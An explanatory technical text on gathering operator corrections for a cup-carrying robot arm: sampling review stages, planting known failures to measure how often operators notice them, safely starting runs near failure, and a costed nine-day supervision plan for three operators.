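The team can sample some stages of a task more heavily than others. *I3L* divides each task into 50 intervals and plots how often people were in control in each. A stage with almost no takeovers may be easy, or it may contain a hazard that everyone overlooks, so it deserves extra reviews. The team should still sample every stage and record the probability it used for each.

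For some failures, the reviewer can skip most of the recording. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) had to label states from which a robot can't recover, such as after it pushes an object off the table. Once the robot reaches such a state, every later state is also irrecoverable, so a person can find the first one by checking the middle of the recording, discarding half, and repeating. A recording of 1,000 steps needs about 10 checks. In simulation, their robot also learned to ask for help when it was stuck, and needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps.

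This shortcut works only if the problem lasts. An arm that presses too hard for two seconds and then lets go may look fine at every point the reviewer checks.

### Planting failures

Airport security uses threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. Because the locations of these weapons are known, the method measures how often screeners notice them.

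A robot team could do something similar by occasionally making the arm carry an empty plastic cup towards the edge. If the operator takes over in 12 of 20 of these planted failures, the estimated takeover probability is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 36 to 81 per cent. The corrections can go into the dataset, but the software must not treat the planted movements as the policy's own behaviour.

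Planted failures also make danger more common, which may keep operators alert. The measured probability that they notice a failure may therefore be too high for sessions without planted failures. Operators might also learn to recognise the planted ones. The method only tests for hazards that somebody has thought of, whereas a random review can find new ones.

### Does better coverage require more danger?

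Asking operators to wait longer before intervening would produce more corrections from dangerous states but would also put people and equipment at risk. In the four-level example, the tolerant operator allowed 106 failures and the cautious operator only 2. That many failures may be acceptable when the robot is handling plastic cups, but not when a person is standing next to the arm.

Late corrections can also be less useful. In an example from *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, an expert takes over just before a robot hits a tree. The correction shows the robot how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on its path.

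A team can instead put the robot into a dangerous state on purpose, with the operator already in control so that reaction time no longer matters. The cautious operator would need about 1,645 ordinary drifts to supply 50 level-4 corrections, but only 50 starts if the team places the cup at level 4 each time. The team can do this in a simulator, or on the real robot with a plastic cup, a rim around the table, and limits on speed and force.

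These precautions can make the examples less realistic. A policy might learn to recover only when its camera sees the rim. A cup that someone has placed near the edge also lacks the motion of one that drifted there. The best starting points therefore come from recordings of the policy's own failures, including how fast things were moving. Even then the gain may be modest, as it was when *LIBERO-RECOVER* added recorded recoveries to its training data.

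Some states, such as an arm swinging towards somebody's head, are too dangerous to recreate with real equipment. The team can practise those in simulation, but it should rely on physical limits to prevent them rather than on a learned recovery.

### A plan for three operators and one robot

Suppose three operators have ten working days to collect corrections for the arm that carries cups, and each run takes about a minute. They spend the first day on calibration and the other nine supervising the robot for six hours a day. The table shows which parts of this plan researchers have tested and which are proposals.

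| Part of the plan | What the team does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Each operator marks 40 recorded runs alone, 10 of them twice. Half of the runs end in failure. The team then compares the marks and writes a list of hazards. | Tested for comparing people; the discussion and list are proposals |
| Supervision | Operators change every half hour, in a different order each day, and take over as soon as they are worried. | Takeovers tested on robots; the half-hour limit comes from other monitoring tasks |
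| Requests from the robot | The robot also asks when a state is novel, risky or above a force limit. | Novelty and risk tested; adding the force limit is a proposal |
| Planted failures | The arm carries an empty cup towards the edge once in each half-hour turn. | Used in airport security; a proposal for robots |
| Random review | Operators who are off duty check 30 one-minute stretches a day from a colleague's turn, with the force log. | Proposal; labelling recordings afterwards tested in simulation |
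| Starts near failure | The team starts six extra runs a day with a plastic cup at level 4, behind a removable rim. | Tested for evaluating policies; this way of collecting corrections is a proposal |
| Records | The software stores the operator, the policy version and the reason for each handover. | Proposal |

The team retrains the policy after every third day of supervision. By then, each operator has supervised the current version for the same amount of time and at similar times of day, so differences between operators are harder to confuse with differences between policies.

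Over the nine days, the team would supervise 3,240 runs, including 108 planted failures, or 36 for each operator. Thirty-six failures are enough to distinguish an operator who catches nine in ten from one who catches half, but not to rank operators with similar catch rates. The team would also collect 54 corrections from level 4 and review 270 uncorrected stretches. If the reviewers found no hazards, the team could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.1 per cent of uncorrected stretches contained a hazard the reviewers could recognise.

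If the review finds a hazard, the team has to work out why the operator didn't intervene. A hazard like soup over a keyboard requires a new rule on the list, while a slip that happened when the operator was looking away requires shorter turns or more requests from the robot. If the hazard shows up only in the force log, the team should make the robot stop at a force limit and give operators force feedback before they record any more corrections.
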